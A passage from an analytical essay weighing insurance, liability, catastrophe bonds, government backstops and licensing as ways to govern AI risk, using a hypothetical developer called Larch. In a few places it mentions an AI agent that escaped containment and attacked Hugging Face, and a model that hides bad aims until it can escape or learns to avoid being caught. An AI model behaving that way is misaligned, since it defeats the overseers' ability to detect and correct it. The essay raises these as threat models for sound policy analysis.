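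Competition can keep insurers from using these tools. An insurer that spends $2 million a year inspecting Larch has to recover the money through premiums, while a rival can send a questionnaire and charge less. Research is even harder to justify. If a $20 million study would cut claims across the industry by $100 million, an insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $10 million. Insurers can solve this problem by paying for research jointly.

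Refusing to cover a risk can also fail to reduce it if another insurer will accept it. In 1781, Philadelphia's oldest fire insurer stopped covering houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, a rival opened that would cover them for an extra charge. That was a reasonable outcome if the charge matched the danger, but homeowners could now keep their trees and still get insurance.

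### Boilers, wiring and cars

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because both have to work out how harm happens and which precautions are worth taking. They collected examples of insurers that wrote safety codes, audited their customers and spread better methods.

Boilers are a famous case of insurers making their customers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. It sold inspection and insurance together, and its inspectors saw enough boilers to learn what made them explode. Boilers suited this approach because an inspector could examine the whole machine and the technology changed slowly. An explosion also tended to wreck the customer's own factory, so the customer wanted a good inspection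 too. But insurers weren't solely responsible for making boilers safer. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote boiler rules, and engineers published a national code about a decade later.

Fire insurers did something similar for electricity. In 1894 they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Two years later, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose safety codes most American states and cities have since written into law. The codes have no legal force until governments adopt them, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers encourage adoption by charging more where a community enforces its code badly.

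American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results, so manufacturers can't choose an easier test. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The crash ratings can't explain much of that fall, because the Institute began them only in 1995, after most of it had happened. But insurers also pushed for tougher laws. In 1983 the car insurer State Farm persuaded the Supreme Court that the government had wrongly dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts.

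Compulsory car insurance seems to have made drivers less careful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them were making insurance compulsory, and found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Insurers may therefore have made cars safer and drivers more careless at the same time. This is plausible because cars can be tested in a laboratory, but nobody could watch every driver.

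Workplace insurance shows a similar pattern. Trout notes that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable for accidents and insurers had sent in safety engineers. But the economist Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose after states introduced workers' compensation. Miners often worked underground out of sight of supervisors and inspectors, who could do little to enforce safe habits.

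### What cyber insurance achieved

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that enthusiasts had exaggerated how much insurers regulate. They gave examples of insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, or helped customers avoid blame without making them safer.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI. In 2012, American officials met experts to discuss how to expand it, in the hope that insurers would find out which defences worked and reward customers for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, in which a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if some old accounts lacked it. Most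 insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read more than 100 policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, many adjusted it for revenue or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also considered the company's security. The study examined how insurers set prices and did not measure whether insured companies suffered fewer attacks.

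Insurance can even make it harder to learn from a cyberattack, because insurers frequently supply the lawyers involved. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They heard that lawyers often told investigators not to write down how a company could improve its defences, in case victims used the document against it in court.

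Then ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled many premiums and became stricter. Trout says that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some defences to require, including multi-factor authentication. This is progress, but it came about 20 years after the first cyber policies, and only after heavy losses.

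### Where Schwarcz and Wolff part from Trout

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they accept that insurers could price the risk of self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent. They doubt that insurers can price the risk of harm from chatbots and agents, because companies hide many incidents and the technology keeps changing. They want government to require incident reports, tests and audits now.

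Trout replied to them in a 2026 article, also published by the Institute for Law & AI. He accepts much of their account of cyber insurance but disagrees about what follows from it.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers need records of past losses, which don't yet exist for AI. Trout replies that an insurer can cheaply test an AI system by attacking it to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He is right about the tests, but an insurer needs more information to set a premium. A test may show that Larch's agent leaks data when an attacker tricks it, but not how often attackers will try or how much a court will award.

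They also disagree about whether a premium has to reward each company's own precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff think a premium based on revenue gives a company no financial reason to be safer. Trout argues that it still slows a reckless industry, because a company that does more business pays more. If every developer paid 1% of its revenue, Larch would owe $200 million on revenue of $20 billion. Halving its sales would save it $100 million, but it would save nothing by containing its agents. This would be a tax on AI, which might be useful, but it wouldn't apply to models that Larch uses only internally.

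The main difference is that each side has a different kind of insurer in mind. Schwarcz and Wolff describe companies that compete for customers and don't want to annoy them with inspections. Trout agrees that this market would work badly for catastrophic risk. He wants AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would let government create a compulsory joint insurer if they refused. Such an insurer could afford to fund research because it would keep most of the benefit. It would also resemble the nuclear operators' arrangements, with the same risk that members are too lenient with one another.

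Trout's best evidence for insurers' judgement comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, he says, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Three Mile Island at first seemed to support the insurers' estimate. But one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years is closer to the government's figure, though plants have also become safer. The insurers may also have been counting smaller accidents, in which case the two estimates measure different things.

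Both sides want the law to require more disclosure. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also suggests that better information would let insurers price more kinds of AI risk. But insurance probably won't work without liability law behind it, as comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out.

### AI insurance at the end of 2026

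Most insurance against AI losses is accidental. It comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. An insurer that doesn't know it has taken on a risk can't charge for it or ask the customer to reduce it.

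There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers specialise. Munich Re concentrates on models whose accuracy declines, Armilla on false output and other AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it may overstate what they would pay.

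Policy limits are low for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. CSIS reports a maximum of $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from AIUC. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which isn't available anywhere.

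Smaller customers have more choice. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists misdirected payments, exposed data, discrimination and injuries among the harms the policy may cover. But policies like these mostly give insurers influence over companies that use AI. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at a year of that customer's fees, so an insurer that pays for the customer's losses may recover little from OpenAI.

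Insurers are preparing to remove AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse to pay because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

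CSIS calls this a retreat and warns that many businesses can't do what they can't insure. That may come true, but so far insurers have mostly filed exclusions without using them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their use as limited. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated or unwarranted. In the autumn Marsh, the largest insurance broker, said it would advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

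The reasons for caution are still sound. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. AI did badly partly because a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also can't see how a customer uses AI, so the riskiest customers can buy cover at an ordinary price. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, companies that had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in buying cover, which may be a sign of this problem.

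Hugging Face's cyber insurance could well pay for the attack on it, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), because such policies usually cover a break-in whoever or whatever did it. The company whose agent escaped may have more trouble getting its insurers to pay. Its cyber policy might not cover damage to others, and its professional liability policy will generally pay only if someone alleges that the company itself did something wrong. Bloomberg Law also describes some policies written for AI that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

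Insurance could also give the White House accord some force. David Sacks has suggested that if staff report a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover executives who are sued personally. That would give executives a reason to fix such problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them in writing, as the lawyers did after cyberattacks.

### AIUC-1 and the evidence for it

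AIUC links insurance to testing more directly than most insurers do. To buy its insurance, a company must first be certified under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators then retest the company's agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

This design is sensible because quarterly tests suit a changing product better than an annual questionnaire, and a company gets something valuable for passing. The founders also know the field. One worked at Anthropic, and another was chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025).

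AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. If it bears the losses from a bad certificate, it has a stronger reason than an ordinary certifier to certify carefully. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, backs AIUC, so AIUC's losses would depend on how it shares claims with the insurers there. A firm that earns commission on policies while others pay the claims has much the same incentives as a certifier paid by its customers.

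CSIS presents AIUC-1 as an example of verification that companies buy to get insurance. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, sponsored that research, so CSIS isn't wholly disinterested. The ElevenLabs policy shows that a company will accept tests in return for insurance, but it doesn't show that the tests prevent harm.

Claims records would be better evidence. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones cause a claim each year. An independent researcher would need to follow roughly 1,100 of each for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might exist because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. Until such records exist, a second team could repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution audits.

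### Weil's mandatory insurance

Weil would make insurance compulsory for frontier developers. A policy would cover the whole company, usually for a year, and the premium would depend on factors such as its training runs, test results and how it releases models. Small updates wouldn't need a new policy. The insurer would reassess the developer if it began a new frontier training run, released the weights of a model it had previously offered only through its own servers, or built something more capable than the insurer had evaluated. These triggers would apply even to models the developer never sells, which many rules on market access would miss.

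The insurer could hire the same experts a certifier would, or pay an independent firm to do the tests. Weil suggests adding the requirement to the FRONTIER Act, though that bill is about to lapse.

He thinks government could supervise this without expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough capital and behaved properly. This seems too optimistic. Weil wants the minimum to vary with circumstances, so someone would have to judge how dangerous a model skilled at cyberattack is to decide whether it needs $1 billion of cover or $20 billion. Government would also have to define "frontier developer" and decide whether Larch could use a captive, an insurer that Larch owns. Trout would ban pure captives for these risks, because a subsidiary is a poor check on its parent.

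A harder decision arises if nobody will sell the required cover. With today's limits, a $5 billion minimum might stop every developer without billions of its own to set aside. Weil would accept a slowdown if premiums reflected real danger, but insurers might refuse because they didn't understand the risk. If Larch can't operate without insurance, a refusal by every insurer would in effect deny it a licence without any public authority having decided to. Government could set a lower minimum at first or create a joint insurer.

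### Would insurers judge better than paid certifiers?

Weil claims that insurers would judge developers more accurately than certifiers do, at least for losses that insurers can pay, because mistakes cost insurers money. If an insurer wrongly believed that Larch contains its agents, and charged $18 million a year to cover expected annual damages of $40 million, it would lose an average of $22 million a year. A certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee unless someone exposed the error.

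This is a real advantage, but it depends on how often claims arrive. If Larch causes 80 claims a year of $500,000 each, the insurer will discover its mistake within months. The same average yearly loss of $40 million could instead come from a 2% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, which a large pool of insurers might be able to pay. The insurer would then have an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, during which it would collect $180 million and seem to have judged Larch correctly. It also couldn't learn much from other developers, because there are only a handful to insure.

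Larch could also shop for an insurer. If five insurers make honest estimates that typically miss by $10 million in either direction, the lowest will be about $28 million on average, well below the true figure of $40 million. Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for this, and an insurer that keeps charging too little will eventually run out of money. Insurance therefore corrects the bias better than certification does, but perhaps only after an expensive accident.

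Even an insurer that predicts accurately is predicting its own payments, which can differ greatly from the harm an accident causes. It has no financial reason to prevent harm to people who can't sue. If it will pay at most $50 million, it also gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce a $5 billion accident to a $100 million one, because it pays $50 million either way. It would still gain from precautions that make accidents less likely.

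Cyber insurance is the most direct test of whether insurers make firms safer, and it counts against the idea that bearing the risk is enough. Cyber insurers had their own money at stake and still relied on questionnaires for years. Weil concedes that more is needed, and asks for compulsory cover, adequate capital, and deductibles or similar cost-sharing. Compulsory cover would bring in developers that now go without insurance, but it wouldn't stop insurers from competing to offer the easiest inspection. Requiring every insurer to use the same independent tests would help more.

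Weil is probably right about harms that are frequent, easy to trace and small enough for the insurer to pay mostly by itself, including bad payments by agents and many data leaks. He argues that precautions against these harms, such as strong containment and protection against model theft, also reduce the risk of losses too large to insure. The attack on Hugging Face supports him, because the same weak containment could have led to something much worse. Pathogens are a harder case because a model that could help someone start a pandemic might never cause a small claim first, so an insurer that learns from claims would have no warning.

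## Can insurers and courts deal with a catastrophe too large to pay for?

Insurers can easily handle a risk when claims are frequent, small and unrelated. In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed eight conditions that make a risk insurable, which Leung and colleagues reduce to six. Losses must happen by chance, be mostly independent of one another and have a maximum size. The insurer must be able to estimate how likely and how large they are. Both sides must find the premium acceptable, and customers must not cause losses on purpose or become careless once they are insured.

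Extreme AI risk clearly fails three of these conditions. Insurers can't easily estimate it because no AI catastrophe has happened. This alone needn't stop them. Weil points out that they covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and commercial nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Trout found that insurers had priced catastrophes fairly well when they had thought about the danger beforehand. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

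Insurers have thought about AI catastrophes, but there is no agreement on how likely they are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Many others thought it far less likely. If the yearly chance of a covered catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected yearly payout on $10 billion of cover ranges from $1 million to $100 million.

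The losses would also be correlated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $200 million is below 1 in 500, so the insurer needs fairly little capital. If every customer relies on the same AI model and all the claims arrive together, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

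An insurer can spread its risk on houses by covering some in Ohio and some in Florida, because one hurricane won't hit both. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that cyber insurers can't spread their risk by place, company size or industry. The same applies to AI, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

Finally, the damage could exceed all the private capital available. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate Weil uses. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they needed it for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover.

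### A premium that reflects 1% of the risk

Insurers respond to losses of this size by limiting what they will pay. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If Larch's insurer will pay at most $10 billion, its expected payout is $10 million a year, so the premium reflects 1% of the expected cost.

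Insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so Larch might pay a $50 million premium. Its incentive to be careful would still be far too small. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society but would save the insurer $5 million. Even if the premium fell by half, Larch would save only $25 million.

A larger insurance policy would help with a $1 trillion loss, because courts and insurers would still exist to handle the claims. It would not help with extinction, because there would be nobody to sue, as the financial columnist Levine observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025). It also would not help if a catastrophe left survivors but destroyed the courts and the financial system. A promise to pay after such an event cannot deter anyone, whether a developer, an insurer or a government makes it.

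Money that a developer pays beforehand can still deter it. The proposals for repairing insurance and liability therefore differ in an important way:

| Proposal | When developers pay | Who else pays after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payments, as in nuclear power | After an accident at any one of them | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees |
| A backstop, as for terrorism | Mostly in premiums beforehand | Taxpayers, up to a limit |
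| Catastrophe bonds | Every year beforehand | Investors, up to what they put in |
| Trout's indemnity programme | Before each large training run | The government |
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a smaller accident | Nobody |

### Shared payments in nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up layered insurance for the American nuclear industry. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* describes the present arrangement, in which owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute to a second layer. They pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens.

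According to the Congressional Research Service, in CRS (2025), each of 95 reactors would owe up to $158.0 million, for a total of $15.0 billion. Adding the first layer brings the combined total to $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise each share to $165.9 million and the combined total to about $16.3 billion. Owners can spread their payments over several years. They have never had to make any, because the claims from Three Mile Island came to only about $71 million.

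The Act also caps the industry's liability at the sum of these layers. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims for damage above the cap, but it hasn't set aside any money. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion, so a comparable American accident could leave most of the cost unpaid.

A similar pool would give the victims of an AI catastrophe more money. If each of the five developers in the earlier example had to pay $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, victims would have $100 billion to share. Each developer would also have a stake in how the others behave. A rival with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would cost each of the others an expected $20 million a year. At a 5% chance, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, which would give the four careful developers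 a strong reason to pay for inspectors or ask the government to stop the reckless one.

This improves prevention only if the other four developers can restrain the reckless one, whose share of the bill stays at $20 billion however dangerous it is. The money is also less certain than in nuclear power, because reactors can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, while an AI catastrophe might wipe out the value of all five developers at once.

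The cap weakens the incentive to limit the largest accidents. A precaution that would reduce a $200 billion accident to a $50 billion one would save the nuclear industry nothing, because the industry would pay about $16 billion either way. The cap exists mainly to encourage investment, as the NRC says, and a similar cap for AI would encourage investment in a product whose risks nobody understands nearly as well.

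Private insurers have also remained cautious. Trout reports that the nuclear insurance pool offers little more cover, adjusted for inflation, than it did in 1957. The pool inspects each site and charges more for the worse ones, and its ratings agree reasonably well with those of the NRC and INPO, the industry's own inspectorate. But these surcharges apply only to the first $500 million.

### The terrorism backstop

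Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Banks often require insurance before they lend, so the withdrawal of cover held up large construction projects.

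The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. If a certified attack is large enough, the federal government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. Insurers and the government together pay no more than $100 billion a year. The government doesn't charge insurers for this protection in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies.

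A similar backstop for AI could keep the economy running after an attack or accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. The think tank CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for correlated losses that the private market can't absorb.

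Whether a government backstop encourages prevention depends on its price. Suppose the government covers $90 billion of losses above Larch's $10 billion policy. If the government charges nothing, victims can receive ten times as much, but Larch has no new reason to be careful. If it charges the expected payout of $90 million a year and lowers the charge in line with the risk, Larch saves $45 million a year by halving the risk. The terrorism programme follows the first model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

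*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes for AI could make the public bear the losses while companies keep the profits, and could start a race to the bottom in regulation. The best reply is that the public already bears this risk. Trout argues that no government could credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or let a vital industry collapse, and developers may be counting on that. An explicit backstop at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as safety measures or contributions.

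The terrorism programme also helps insurers think about attacks that haven't happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how it gives them information about possible losses where past data are of little use. Such exercises would be worth copying even without the subsidy, because insurers have coped much better with dangers they had considered in advance.

### Catastrophe bonds

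In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising money from investors who already bet on hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would sponsor a bond, and investors would put their money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the money would pay for the damage and the investors would lose it.

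Unlike an ordinary promise to pay, the bonds set money aside in advance, but they wouldn't raise much. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want that back, plus another 8% to 12% for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the amount raised each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between about $350 million and $500 million. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

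To encourage prevention, an independent index would score each developer's safety, and developers with worse scores would pay more for a bond. The scores would be useful information, but the difference in price is again too small to matter much. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on safety and compliance won't change its plans to save a few million on a bond.

The event that triggers payment is also hard to define. Waiting for a court judgment could take years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but an actual disaster might not set it off. Basing payment on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the rest.

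Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This would be weak evidence, because investors might also avoid bonds they didn't understand, or bonds that would lose their value just as the stock market fell. The prices wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction. An investor loses nothing extra if her bond defaults when everyone dies, so she has no reason to ask for a higher return for that risk.

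### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers in advance for the whole risk of a disaster and cover the losses if one occurs. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a set level of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

If the fee matched the expected harm, Larch would pay $1 billion for its 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and would save $500 million by halving that chance. This restores the incentive to reduce risk, which is almost entirely lost under a $10 billion policy. Unlike the terrorism backstop or the bonds, the fee could in principle discourage risks of extinction too, because the developer pays it before any catastrophe happens. A promise of compensation would be worthless after extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments can't pay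 for an existential catastrophe either.

Someone still has to estimate the probability. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. Suppose 40% say that a certain training run has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but respondents had predicted that only 25% would. The people who gave that answer earn more because it was more common than predicted. The method assumes that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. If so, experts can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

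Developers would want to understate the risk to pay less. Trout's remedies include ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, drawing most respondents from independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes. These should help with dishonesty, but they can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

The fee would also have to reward the right precautions. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, so operators couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could create a similar problem. The survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its models.

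For extinction, the fee depends almost entirely on its probability, which nobody knows. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance would mean a fee of $80 billion, which would stop almost any training run. A chance of one in 100 million would mean $800 million, which the largest developers could afford. The survey's result would in effect determine whether training could go ahead, as a licensing agency's decision does.

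Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research, with more going to projects that more developers support. Under his formula, a project's budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This would do more for prevention than most of the other proposals, since developers otherwise have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals.

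Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) combines several of these ideas. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. Stetler draws on insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice. He hopes to avoid "brittle regulation or predictive licensing regimes".

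The first two layers would mostly help with losses that developers and insurers can already pay. The federal layer would add to prevention mainly by requiring developers to meet changing criteria to be eligible. But if Larch can't operate without insurance, and can't get insurance without federal approval of its safety practices, the government is already deciding whether Larch may operate. Federal insurance could also be priced too low. The federal flood programme has long charged many homeowners too little, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion.

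### Damages for a near miss

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for developers whose careless conduct causes a small accident and could also have caused an uninsurable disaster. The developer would pay these damages for the disaster risk, on top of ordinary compensation for the accident.

Suppose Larch's conduct creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion harm. The expected cost is $1 billion. The same conduct has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that somebody can take to court. To make Larch expect to pay the full $1 billion, the award after the smaller accident would have to be

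$1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion

Larch might not have $100 billion. If it could pay only $50 billion, it would expect to pay $500 million, half the cost of the risk. That is still far more than under the other proposals except Trout's fee. Near-miss damages could therefore be a powerful incentive even when the company can't pay in full, though they wouldn't increase compensation for the victims of an actual catastrophe.

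American courts would probably resist such an award, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the smaller accident did $100 million of harm, Weil's award would be a thousand times as large. Trout raises this constitutional problem, and adds that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find and that courts would make erratic guesses about the risk of catastrophe. He also thinks the awards would send developers such a noisy signal that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

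A developer could also prevent smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a filter would halve the chance of the smaller accident but leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Installing it would cut Larch's expected damages from $1 billion to $500 million, so Larch would pay up to $500 million for it. The court could in theory correct for this by doubling the award to $200 billion, but Larch would be even less able to pay that.

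Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. The award should be large if preventing the smaller accident would also have prevented the catastrophe, and small if it would have made little difference. This is the right principle, but to apply it a jury would have to estimate how much the missing precaution would have changed the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

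The method also depends on a victim choosing to sue. Hugging Face chose not to, even though it knew exactly who had attacked it. A possible award of $100 billion would persuade many victims to sue, but it would also give one victim a fortune for a risk that everyone had shared, unless the law sent most of the money to the public.

### When ordinary precautions aren't enough

Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme risks. This is plausible for agents that break into other companies' systems, because small and large failures of this kind may begin the same way.

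But ordinary losses may justify spending much less on a precaution than the extreme risk does. Suppose Larch can spend $10 million a year on basic containment and save $25 million in claims. Its insurer will insist on that. Another $200 million of containment would save only $5 million more in claims, but would halve the $1 billion expected cost of a catastrophe. Society should want Larch to spend the extra $200 million, but Larch has no financial reason to spend it and its insurer has none to require it.

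The overlap is smaller still for risks that give no early warning, such as engineered pathogens or an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Weil describes the second danger in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, contrasting a system that reveals its bad aims early with one that waits. He has also written that liability deters large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them, and that he isn't sure any politically realistic policy would do much about the others.

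Some ordinary precautions might even hide such a system. If Larch retrains its model every time the model does something that leads to a claim, the model may develop better aims, or it may learn to avoid being caught. Claims and the premium would fall in both cases.

Insurance may also overlook a model that Larch uses only internally to build its successor, because the model has no customers to complain and the danger lies in what later models will be able to do. Reducing ordinary risks can also add to the danger. If power companies let the same model run their grids because it has become more reliable, each grid may have fewer small failures, but a single hidden fault could affect all of them.

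### Does a regulator know any better?

Critics of licensing can fairly reply that a government agency doesn't know these probabilities either. Weil argues that agencies understand AI systems less well than the labs that build them, and Trout expects an agency to struggle to get the information it would need. Neither governments nor insurers foresaw the attacks of 11 September. In the 1970s, the government's estimate of nuclear risk differed widely from the insurers', and it isn't clear which was better.

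Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. Liability can do this for harms a developer can pay for. For larger harms, Weil himself wants targeted public oversight, and Trout says in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that he doesn't claim insurance can fully replace regulation.

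An agency has one advantage over an insurer: it doesn't need to set a price for the risk. Suppose containment costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the cost if the chance without it is above 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500. One expert may think the chance is 0.1% and another 5%, but the agency should require containment whichever is right. An insurer offering $10 billion of cover would have to choose between expected payouts of $10 million and $500 million a year. It would lose money on average if it chose too low a figure, and lose the customer if it chose one too high.

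American regulators licensed dozens of nuclear reactors, with containment buildings and emergency cooling, before 1975, when the government got its first detailed estimate of the chance of a meltdown. They asked whether a plant could survive certain accidents, without determining how often those accidents would happen.

The disagreement does matter when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the agency couldn't tell whether $200 million of containment was worthwhile. It would need stronger evidence to stop a release, because that costs more than containment. A delay that costs $3 billion is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points.

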